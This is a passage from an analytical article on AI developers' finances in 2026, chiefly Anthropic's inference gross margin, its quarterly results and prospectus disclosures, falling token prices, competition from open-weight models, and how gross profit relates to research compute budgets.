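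Palazzolo reports the 85% margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, which The Information published after the prospectus appeared. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and AI economics, uses the same number and calls it the inference gross margin. The Irish Times had earlier reported a margin above 80% and specified that it excluded training costs and partners' shares of revenue.

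The two figures agree. An 85% margin on first-half revenue of $16.3 billion means that serving cost $2.4 billion, which is 27% of the $8.9 billion compute bill. In general,

inference gross margin = 1 − (serving's share of compute × compute expense / revenue)

The table applies this formula to the first half of 2026.

| Serving's share of compute | Serving cost | Inference gross margin |
|---|---|---|
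| 20% | $1.8bn | 89% |
| 27% | $2.4bn | 85% |
| One third | $3.0bn | 82% |
| Half | $4.5bn | 73% |
| All of it | $8.9bn | 45% |

"Less than a third" therefore means a margin above 82%. The two figures agree, so Downing and The Information are probably describing the same thing, but this isn't independent confirmation because both figures may come from the same estimate. The agreement also doesn't show which period they are describing, since at an 85% margin, serving would also have taken less than a third of compute in the second quarter alone (31%) and over the whole nine months (27%).

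Anthropic has a reason to prefer a low estimate of serving costs, but only a large error would change the conclusion. Even if half of all its compute had served customers, the margin would have been 73%.

It isn't clear whether the 85% includes the cost of serving free users. That cost probably matters much less to Anthropic than to OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. At OpenAI's 2025 cost per free user, 100 million free users would have cost Anthropic about $0.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly one percentage point of margin.

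Including free users matters much more for OpenAI. Anthropic's margin is 15 points higher than OpenAI's 70% for paying users, and more than 50 points higher than OpenAI's 33% for all users. Some of the gap may reflect the later date of Anthropic's figure.

### The mistaken 44%

Before the prospectus came out, several people calculated a much lower gross margin for Anthropic. PitchBook (2026) inferred from compute data that it was about 44% in the second quarter. The news site TensorFeed reports that Anthropic was spending 56 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, down from 71 cents in the previous quarter. PitchBook probably got 44% by subtracting that 56 cents from a dollar.

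This calculation mistakenly counts all compute as a cost of serving customers, when most of it went to research. The same method gives 45% with the actual figures for the first half (the last row of the table above) and 43% for the first nine months. In the second quarter, compute actually cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, so the method would have given 52%.

PitchBook had calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required a gross margin of 40% to 50%, and it took the 44% as confirmation. The mistake matters more for someone estimating a training budget. Gross profit on first-half revenue was $13.8 billion at an 85% margin. A 45% margin gives only $7.3 billion, because it also deducts $6.5 billion of research compute. A forecaster who subtracts research compute from the $7.3 billion has therefore subtracted it twice, and concludes that less than $1 billion was left for salaries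 and everything else.

The number is still useful as a measure of the share of revenue left after paying for all compute. If it is positive, revenue covered the company's entire computing bill. SemiAnalysis seems to use a similar measure when it gives Anthropic a "compute margin" of 41%, alongside an inference gross margin of 85%. It can't be using OpenAI's definition of compute margin, which subtracts only the cost of serving paying users, because Anthropic's would then be at least 85%.

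With research compute separated out, Anthropic's first-half figures fit the budget identity from the first section. Gross profit was $13.8 billion and other costs were $8.0 billion, which left $5.8 billion to cover $6.5 billion of research compute. The $0.7 billion shortfall was the operating loss. OpenAI, by contrast, was still losing money in early 2026 before paying for any research. This comparison understates the difference, because Anthropic's other costs include its researchers' salaries, while OpenAI's loss excludes them.

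### From −94% to 85%

Anthropic's margin was −94% in 2024. It spent $1.94 on chips and electricity for every dollar customers paid for access to its models, according to gu-log's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of a thread by the research firm. For 2025, The Information reported a margin of 40%, which means serving cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. From that margin, Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion on training. In the first half of 2026, serving cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

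The fall is so steep that the 2025 figure may not have measured the same thing. We can partly check this against the filing. Epoch AI's two amounts add up to $6.8 billion of compute for 2025. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of that year was $4.4 billion, which leaves $2.4 billion for the last three. That is plausible, because it falls between the average of $1.5 billion a quarter earlier in the year and the $3.4 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026. But the total would still look plausible if a few hundred million dollars of the $2.7 billion had been partners' shares of revenue instead of compute. In that case, the 2025 margin on today's definition would have been closer to 50%.

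SemiAnalysis estimates that each megawatt of computing capacity Anthropic uses for serving now brings in more than $60 million a year, up from about $16 million last year. If serving cost 60% of revenue in 2025, a megawatt cost about $9.6 million a year. At the same cost and $60 million of revenue, serving would take 16% of revenue, for a margin of 84%. So if Anthropic did earn almost four times as much per megawatt, nearly all of the rise in margin could have happened without any fall in the cost of a megawatt.

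It could have done that in several ways, one of which is to get more tokens out of the same electricity. SemiAnalysis had earlier estimated that the margin rose from 38% to over 70% within a year, and the economist DeLong, in reconstructing that estimate, cites large improvements in hardware and software. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, and SemiAnalysis analysts think this helps it benefit quickly when any of them releases something better.

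Another way is to sell more valuable tokens. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, compared with $20 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. About 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released since April, according to SemiAnalysis. Its margin still seems to have stayed above 80%, which is evidence against the worry, described earlier, that margins must shrink as customers move to the newest and most expensive models. This may be because usage fees made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions only 21%, so when a model needs more tokens to finish a task, the customer usually pays for them.

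Demand also grew faster than Anthropic had planned, so its chips were probably in use more of the time, which lowers the cost of each token. In the second quarter, revenue rose 144% while compute expense rose 64%.

SemiAnalysis also puts Anthropic's "incremental" gross margin, the margin on added revenue alone, at close to 90%. This is weak evidence that the overall margin will keep rising, because revenue grew so fast that the incremental margin can't differ much from the current overall one. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.2 billion. If the margin was 40% then and 85% a year later, the margin on the added $15.1 billion was 88%.

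### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation from the amended prospectus. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. It also took a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for a program that matches employees' charitable donations with company shares.

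The donation charge alone is larger than the loss. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same percentage as in the second quarter. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, predicted a profit of more than $1 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic reported a loss instead, but if they didn't expect the charge, their forecast was close to right about the underlying business.

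The adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and stock pay, shows the effect of expensive compute more clearly. It fell from 19% to 15%. Compute costs rose by 10 cents per dollar of revenue from the second quarter, while the remaining costs fell by about 6 cents per dollar because revenue had grown faster than they had. Price cuts also lowered the margin by reducing revenue.

*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) says Anthropic needed short-term compute because it usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The paper compares Anthropic to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not the seats are full. The third quarter shows the opposite risk, of having too few planes and having to charter more at a high price. The extra cost results from the cautious ordering that Dario Amodei defended in February. OpenAI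 had the same problem in 2025.

Some of the $5.0 billion probably went to SpaceX. One SemiAnalysis analyst counts the SpaceX contract among Anthropic's flexible, short-term agreements. At full price, the contract would have cost $3.75 billion over the quarter. If so, Zitron was right that the discount in May and June made the second quarter look better than a normal one. But the return to full price didn't by itself push Anthropic into a loss.

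The effect on the inference gross margin depends on whether Anthropic used the expensive short-term compute to serve customers or for research. If serving took the same 27% of the compute bill as in the first half, it cost $2.7 billion and the margin was 84%, hardly lower than before. If Anthropic had served customers with all of the short-term compute and no other compute, serving would have cost $5.0 billion and the margin would have been 71%. The money left over would be the same in both cases, because a higher serving cost would mean a lower research cost.

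### What the filing leaves out

Strauss and O'Reilly, who run the AI Disclosures Project, criticized the filing the day after it was amended with third-quarter results. They object that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or how much it earns through each of them, although more than 40% of its revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. SemiAnalysis puts the share at about 48%. Anthropic also hadn't filed its contracts to buy computing from these companies, and Strauss and O'Reilly think existing SEC rules require it to do so.

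The 85% margin is calculated before subtracting these payments. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay through cloud companies as revenue and records the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing cost. Suppose customers pay $100, of which $45 comes through cloud companies, and these companies keep a fifth of the $45. The fifth is a guess based on the share of revenue OpenAI pays Microsoft.

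| | Sales booked gross | Sales booked net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $91 |
| Serving cost | $15 | $15 |
| Gross margin | 85% | 84% |
| Partners' share still to subtract | $9 | 0 |
| Left for everything else | $76 | $76 |

Switching to OpenAI's practice of booking most such sales net would therefore hardly change Anthropic's margin, but the amount left over is $76, not $85. If the partners kept 30%, it would be about $72. The accounts set only a very loose upper limit on the partners' share, because the $8.0 billion of other costs for the first half also includes salaries and everything else. Indirect evidence suggests that the share is substantial. Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) found that the operating margin of Amazon's cloud business rose by 2.1 percentage points in a single quarter, mainly because customers spent more on Claude through Amazon's marketplace.

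The same companies invest in Anthropic, sell it computing and sell its models. A cloud company could charge Anthropic less for chips in return for a larger share of Anthropic's sales. Anthropic would have no more money, but its inference gross margin would rise because that margin subtracts the cost of chips and not the partner's share. An outsider would need to see the contracts to know whether the companies have made such a trade.

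The other main omission is operating data. Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens it processes for customers, what it earns and spends per token, or how much of the computing capacity it has ordered is already in use. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the SEC requires oil and gas producers to report how much they produce, their average sale price and their average production cost. They want similar rules for AI companies, with a common definition of a token.

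Anthropic's margin probably rose both because tokens cost less to serve and because they sold for more, but working out how much each contributed would require token counts. Suppose that in 2025 Anthropic sold a million tokens for $10 and spent $6 on serving them. It could have reached a margin of 85% by cutting the cost to $1.50 at the same price, or by selling a million tokens from more capable models for $40 at the same cost. A competitor with an equally good model could quickly force the price back down, while better chips and software would keep saving money even if prices fell.

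Data on capacity would show how Anthropic accounts for idle chips. A company needs enough chips to serve its busiest hour, and if it counts the cost of the spare ones as research when demand is lower, serving looks cheaper. The effect is probably modest, since in DeepSeek's figures it was about four percentage points of gross margin.

Anthropic's compute expense will also become harder to compare from year to year. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly. Its commitments total about $895 billion, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom. Accounting rules treat these leases more like equipment purchases and spread their cost over time, so the expense in a given year may differ from what Anthropic pays for computing that year.

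## Whether competition and falling prices will shrink the margin

The price of AI at any given level of ability has fallen several-fold a year, so the margins of 2026 may not last. Whether they do depends on how fast the cost of serving falls too. For a developer that charges by the token,

inference gross margin = 1 − (serving cost per token / price per token)

If cost and price both halve, the margin stays the same. If the price falls faster, the margin shrinks.

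Suppose a developer sells one unit of tokens at a price of 1 and spends 0.4 serving it. Then the price per unit falls fivefold, the cost per unit falls threefold, and customers buy eight times as many tokens.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 1 | 0.2 |
| Serving cost per unit | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| Units sold | 1 | 8 |
| Revenue | 1 | 1.6 |
| Total serving cost | 0.4 | 1.07 |
| Gross profit | 0.6 | 0.53 |
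| Gross margin | 60% | 33% |

Revenue rises by 60%, but gross profit falls by 11%. A forecaster who looked only at revenue would think the developer had more money for training when it had less. Customers would have to buy nine times as much, rather than eight, to restore the original gross profit.

The result depends heavily on the starting margin. The next table applies the same changes to margins of 33%, which OpenAI had in 2025 with free users included, and 85%, which Anthropic has had in 2026.

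| Starting margin | New margin | Change in gross profit | Growth in volume that keeps gross profit level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | −12% | Turns into a loss | None is enough |
| 60% | 33% | −11% | 9-fold |
| 85% | 75% | +41% | 5.7-fold |

At a 33% margin, the cut takes the price below the serving cost, so every extra sale adds to the loss. At 85%, serving is such a small part of the price that the extra volume more than makes up for the cut. This isn't a forecast for either company. OpenAI, for instance, sells many subscriptions, and it didn't change their prices when it cut its token prices in July 2026.

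### What makes tokens cheaper to serve

Newer chips do more calculation for the same money. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year. Larger batches also lower costs, as the first section showed, but a large, busy service has probably made most of that gain already.

Developers can train a small model to do what only a large one could do a year earlier. A "mixture of experts" model costs less to run than a standard model of the same size, because each token passes through only a few parts of the network.

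Caching also lowered DeepSeek's costs. It matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps, because they reread the whole conversation at each step. Willison (2026), a programmer who logs AI prices, published the token counts for a day of coding with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and about 98% came from the cache.

Better software gets more tokens from the same chips, and AI now writes some of that software. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote the low-level programs that run on its chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. The model also designed and ran experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains don't overlap, together they reduce the cost of a token by about 30%.

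### How fast prices have fallen

In March 2025, Epoch AI published estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI ability was falling. For each of six benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), it picked a score, found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, and fitted a trend to the logarithm of the price. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls began after January 2024, so they covered only about a year.

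Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write so many tokens that their price per token is misleading. Gundlach and colleagues included them by measuring the price of running a whole benchmark, which is the number of tokens a model used multiplied by the price per token. They estimated that, for models with the same score, this price fell about 5-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025 on a set of difficult science questions (90% range 2.4 to 11.5) and 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. They summarize the decline as 5- to 10-fold a year. For programming they had only 13 data points, too few to show that prices had fallen.

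Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of using a model as capable as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold in total. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports much lower annual rates of decline because it tracks prices by market tier, and the models in each tier improve over time.

| Measurement | What stays constant | Fall in price |
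|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to early 2025 | Score on a benchmark | 9- to 900-fold a year, median 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Score on a benchmark, counting all tokens used | 5- to 10-fold a year |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2023–2025 | Ability of the best models of 2023 | About 1,000-fold in total |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, 2020–2026 | Tier of the market | 1.9-fold a year for economy models, 1.6-fold for mid-tier ones |

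### Why price trends don't measure margins

In March 2023, the cheapest model that could match GPT-4 on Epoch AI's set of science questions was GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, it was Microsoft's small model Phi 4, at 12 cents. OpenAI never sold GPT-4 at that price. Because the trend compares OpenAI's large model with Microsoft's small one, it measures what buyers pay for a given ability rather than what either company earned. Epoch AI thought shrinking profit margins might explain some of the fall, but didn't find clear evidence for that.

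Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the effect of competition from that of falling costs by looking at open-weight models. They expect the price of such a model to stay close to the cost of serving it, because anyone can download its parameters and many companies can host it. If so, open-weight prices fall about as fast as costs, and any faster fall in prices across all models comes from shrinking margins.

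On the science questions, prices fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight ones. On mathematics, they fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold. Prices therefore fell faster than costs by a factor of 1.15 on the science questions and 2.5 on mathematics. After a year, a 60% margin would shrink to 54% at the first rate and to zero at the second. The estimates are so uncertain, however, that margins may not have shrunk at all.

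The companies' own margin figures are much better evidence, and they rose. OpenAI's compute margin doubled between January 2024 and October 2025, while the price of a given ability was falling at these rates. OpenAI kept replacing its models with better ones, and its serving cost fell faster than its revenue per unit of paid use.

Forecasters sometimes use the same price trends to estimate technical progress. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold annual fall in prices to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this estimate half the weight in its measure of efficiency gains. Prices are a sound basis for this only if margins on open-weight models stay steady, and they might not. Willison notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement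 before they sell its open-weight Kimi K3 model. At the model's release, seven hosts offered it on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Customers can pay more for each task even when the price per token falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

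Two models with the same token prices can cost very different amounts to use. Running the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's set of tests cost $13,129 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $5,324 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which charges the same per token, according to the company's figures, reproduced by Willison.

When a developer charges by the token, longer answers raise its gross profit per task but not its margin, since each extra token has the same price and cost as the others. In the example at the start of this section, gross profit per token fell from 0.6 to 0.067, so a task would have to use nine times as many tokens to produce as much gross profit as before. A move from short chat answers to agents can easily increase token use by that much.

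Customers have budgets, however. Willison reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Once customers reach such limits, extra tokens per task bring the developer no extra revenue.

### How much more customers buy when prices fall

Economists measure the response to a price change as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which sales volume rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, a price cut leaves revenue unchanged. In the opening example, volume would then rise only fivefold, and gross profit would fall by 44%. The example's eightfold rise in volume implies an elasticity of 1.3, and the elasticity would have to be 1.4 to keep gross profit level.

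Demirer and colleagues used OpenRouter data to compare days on which different hosts of the same model charged different prices, and found a price elasticity of demand just above 1. They conclude that there is little short-run scope for the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more in total on something when it gets cheaper. They warn that they couldn't fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

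The estimate probably exaggerates how much the whole market responds to a price cut in the short run, because some of a cheaper host's customers have merely left a more expensive one. The response could be much larger over several years, because within a year or two companies can build products that were previously too expensive to run.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, gives a far lower figure: a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. But this compares different models, and the cheaper ones are often worse, so it isn't a good guide to what happens when a developer cuts the price of a model that people already like.

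OpenAI provided a better test when it discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which had no discount. OpenAI's revenue from Luna must have risen unless the discount was bigger than about 93%. However, most of OpenAI's gain in share came from other developers' models. When competitors cut their prices in response, each company keeps less of that gain while still charging the lower price.

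The cloud platform Vercel, which also routes its customers' requests to many models, recorded a weaker result for OpenAI. The number of OpenAI tokens nearly doubled from June to July 2026, but their value at list prices rose by only about 15% (Peterson, 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). Assuming OpenAI had a 60% margin on this traffic in June, its gross profit rose only if the average cost of serving a token fell by more than 31%. The cost may have fallen that much, since many of the extra tokens presumably came from smaller models.

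On Vercel's platform, the average price per token across all developers fell by 13.6% in July while spending rose by 37%, according to the company's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Customers therefore bought about 59% more tokens. Much of that growth would have happened without cheaper tokens, because volume had grown by 29% in June, when the price was flat.

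### The price cuts of 2026

Developers cut prices sharply in the second half of 2026, especially for small models. The table, based on Willison's log, shows the price per million output tokens for the current model in each family.

| Model family | June or July 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $6 | $0.50 | −92% |
| Anthropic Haiku | $5 | $0.50 | −90% |
| OpenAI Terra | $15 | $5 | −67% |
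| OpenAI Sol | $30 | $10 | −67% |
| Anthropic Opus | $25 | $20 | −20% |
| Anthropic Fable | $50 | $40 | −20% |

Sol was OpenAI's best model in June. OpenAI has since added a more capable model, Astra, and charges $40 for its latest version. OpenAI's best model now costs a third more per token than its best model did in June, even though the price of every older family has fallen by at least two thirds.

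OpenAI made the first big cut on 30 July, when it reduced the price of Luna by 80%. OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. The gains that OpenAI quantified cut costs by about 30%. If those were its only savings, the new price covers Luna's serving cost only if the margin was above 71% before the cut. OpenAI may have given up a very high margin on Luna, found larger savings than it reported, or accepted a loss to win customers.

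Ten days earlier, Rolfes (2026), an analyst at PitchBook, had estimated in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* that Luna was already losing money at $6. Rolfes assumed that every model cost about $7 per million output tokens to serve. That is 14 times Luna's current price of $0.50, which Anthropic and Meta also charge for their smallest models. It's much more likely that small models cost far less than $7 to serve than that three companies are losing 93 cents of every dollar they spend serving them.

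The list prices of the best models understate how much cheaper agents have become. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, it cut the price of ordinary input and output by 20% but the price of cached input by 60%. Willison's day of coding with Fable would have cost about $83 at the old prices, most of it for cached text, and about $43 at the new ones, or 48% less. Serving cached text takes little computing, so much of this reduction probably comes out of the margin.

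Competition can also lead companies to offer subscribers more for the same price. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by the token. In July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans, and Willison thinks competition from GPT-5.6 Sol forced this decision. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving subscribers to their expensive plans free token credits worth as much as the subscription price.

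Anthropic estimates that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Sacra reports from the company's prospectus. This is only 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, and it lowered the inference gross margin by about half a percentage point. But the price cuts didn't reduce the cost of serving each token, so before counting any extra sales they attracted, the whole $600 million came out of gross profit, slightly more than Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter.

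The quarter ended before Anthropic reduced the price of Fable in November. If Anthropic cut all its prices by 20% and nothing else changed, its margin would fall from 85% to 81% and its gross profit would fall by 24%. For a company with a margin of 33%, the same cut would reduce the margin to 16% and gross profit by 61%. OpenAI would therefore lose a larger share of its gross profit in a long price war, although it has competed more aggressively on price than Anthropic. 金融界 reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its newest models to attract businesses, some of which were looking for a cheaper alternative to Claude.

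### Chinese open-weight models

Many of the cheapest alternatives come from China. Chinese models accounted for 46% of the tokens American businesses used through OpenRouter by July 2026, according to a CNBC investigation cited by Forkast. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.87 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus cost $25. Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, cut some of its prices by as much as 99% in May, according to Fortune (2026). The article attributes low Chinese prices to state support and to American export controls, which left developers short of chips and made them design models that need less computing.

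A low price doesn't necessarily mean a low margin, as DeepSeek's 2025 disclosure suggested. But open weights limit how long a developer can charge far above cost, because another company can host the same model and charge less. American developers don't face that kind of competition for their own models, but they have to persuade customers that their models are worth the higher price.

Most of the spending still goes to closed models. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's platform but received less than 4% of the spending, according to the *AI Gateway Production Index* (Vercel, 2026). Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, so customers paid on average at least about 14 times as much for an Anthropic token as for an open-weight one. Open-weight use also grew quickly in May, but the average price per token rose by almost 20% because spending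 on expensive models grew even faster.

July's fall in the average price may have been the start of a change. In a September Fortune article (2026), Kharazian, an economist at the business-payments company Ramp, says he thinks prices fell partly because developers had to cut them and partly because customers switched to simpler models. Such switching could reduce a developer's gross profit without changing its percentage margin. At a margin of 80%, a price of $0.50 yields $0.40 of gross profit, while a price of $20 yields $16.

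OpenRouter and Vercel are also unusual markets because their customers are software developers who can switch models by changing a setting. These developers are probably more sensitive to price than a large company with a contract. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of all paid AI use. Even among these customers, closed models had 80% of the tokens in Nagle and Yue's data, at six times the average price of open models.

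### How much the best model is worth

A better model can be cheaper overall if mistakes are expensive. Rolfes argues that businesses should compare the full cost of a completed task:

cost per completed task = (token cost per attempt + cost of a failure × (1 − p)) / p

Here p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Rolfes puts the cost of a failure at $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. An attempt with Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 in tokens, and one with Meta's Muse Spark costs $0.13. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, a completed task costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark.

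Rolfes assumed these success rates rather than measuring them, and the result depends on the difference between them. The same formula gives the highest price Anthropic could charge before Muse Spark became the better deal.

| Muse Spark's success rate | Full cost of a task with Muse Spark | Most Anthropic could charge per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $5.83 | $3.55 |
| 80% | $4.41 | $2.27 |
| 85% | $3.15 | $1.13 |
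| 88% | $2.46 | $0.52 |
| 90% | $2.03 | $0.13 |

Anthropic could charge almost six times its actual price of $0.60 with a lead of 15 percentage points, but would have to cut its price if the lead fell to two points. A premium can therefore look secure until a competitor has nearly caught up, and then disappear quickly. It lasts longer where a mistake costs far more than $17, as in legal or medical work, and may not exist for first drafts, where a mistake costs almost nothing.

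By October 2026, one open-weight developer had nearly matched the best closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of ability, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot charged $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus and a fifth of the price of Fable and Astra. Willison writes that no open-weight model had scored so well against the best closed ones before, although Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights.

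Benchmark scores may not measure everything customers pay for. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores, but accounted for under 30% of tokens in 2025. They also found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took customers from older versions and hardly affected other developers. Most companies that used several models gave over 90% of their work to one of them. Habit, reliability and the effort of testing a new model probably help the incumbent.

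Peterson adds that a company needs more than free weights to compete, because serving customers still takes computing capacity and software. Chinese developers might also stop releasing their weights if they catch up with the leaders and have more to gain by selling access themselves.

Google may be a more serious threat to the margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, because it designs its own chips and can subsidize low prices with its advertising profits. It launched its best Gemini 4 models at $10 per million output tokens, but scheduled the price to rise on 1 December to $20, the same as Opus 5.5. Google evidently expected customers to keep paying that much for a leading model.

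Some developer will probably keep earning a high margin on the best model, but that developer may change from year to year. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and that the leading model usually stayed in the lead for only a few months. Forecasters can therefore be more confident of high margins in 2028 for the most advanced models than for Anthropic.

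## Whether gross profit sets the training budget

Knowing every developer's gross margin through 2030 wouldn't be enough to forecast their training budgets. A developer can spend more than its gross profit if investors make up the difference, or spend less and save the rest. OpenAI spent nearly twice its gross profit on research compute in 2025, while Anthropic spent less than half of its gross profit on research compute in the first half of 2026.

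### Research compute compared with gross profit

| | Research compute | Gross profit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.05bn | 4.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6bn | $5.57bn | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $1.8bn | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $6.5bn | $13.8bn | 0.47 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $7.2bn | $14.3bn | 0.50 |

OpenAI's gross profit comes from its audited accounts, and its research compute for 2025 is what it paid Microsoft for research and development. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's figures for 2025. The two rows for 2026 are based on the assumption that 27% of Anthropic's computing served customers, the share implied by the 85% margin Palazzolo reported.

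If the ratio is above 1, gross profit couldn't have paid for research compute even if the company had no salaries, offices or advertising. OpenAI would still have been $5 billion short in 2025. Because it did have other costs, outside finance paid for nearly all of its research. The payments to Microsoft may include some of the cost of serving free users, but the ratio is still 1.5 using Sevilla and colleagues' lower estimate of $8.3 billion.

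A company with a ratio below 1 may still need investors, because it has other costs. Anthropic's ratio was below 1 in the first half of 2026, but it still made an operating loss of $0.7 billion. Some of its costs, such as shares given to employees, used no cash, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion. So customers' payments covered Anthropic's research compute in cash terms, but its revenue fell slightly short in accounting terms.

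Outsiders don't know exactly how much of Anthropic's computing served customers, but this matters less here than it does for the margin. If C is the cost of all computing, S is the part that served customers and R is revenue, then

ratio = (C − S) / (R − S)

The serving cost is subtracted from both the numerator and the denominator. The ratio is therefore above 1 when total computing cost exceeds revenue and below 1 when it is less than revenue, regardless of how the company divides its chips between serving customers and other work. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the ratio would be 0.38 if half of the computing had served customers and 0.55 if almost none had.

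A forecaster can therefore test whether a developer depends on outside finance by comparing its revenue with its whole computing bill. Lorica found that Anthropic earned about 40 cents in revenue per dollar spent on computing in early 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it earned $1.72, according to Sacra. Its revenue overtook its computing bill around the start of 2026. OpenAI's almost certainly won't do so this year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and its revenue for the first three quarters was $22.4 billion. To cover that spending, it would need more than $27 billion in fourth-quarter revenue, almost three times as much as in the third.

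### Where the rest of the money comes from

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money in its history. Sacra puts the company's liquidity at the end of September at $146.6 billion, including $14.8 billion it can borrow under existing credit agreements.

Anthropic has since gone public at $83 a share, above the range it had given investors, valuing it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The IPO raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing, shows the company selling 97% of the shares and existing shareholders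 selling the rest. If that proportion held, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, which would bring its liquidity to roughly $225 billion.

Its compute commitments total $895.4 billion, about four times as much, but they extend to 2045. The table uses the schedule in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
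| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8bn | $70bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7bn | $116bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9bn | $30bn |

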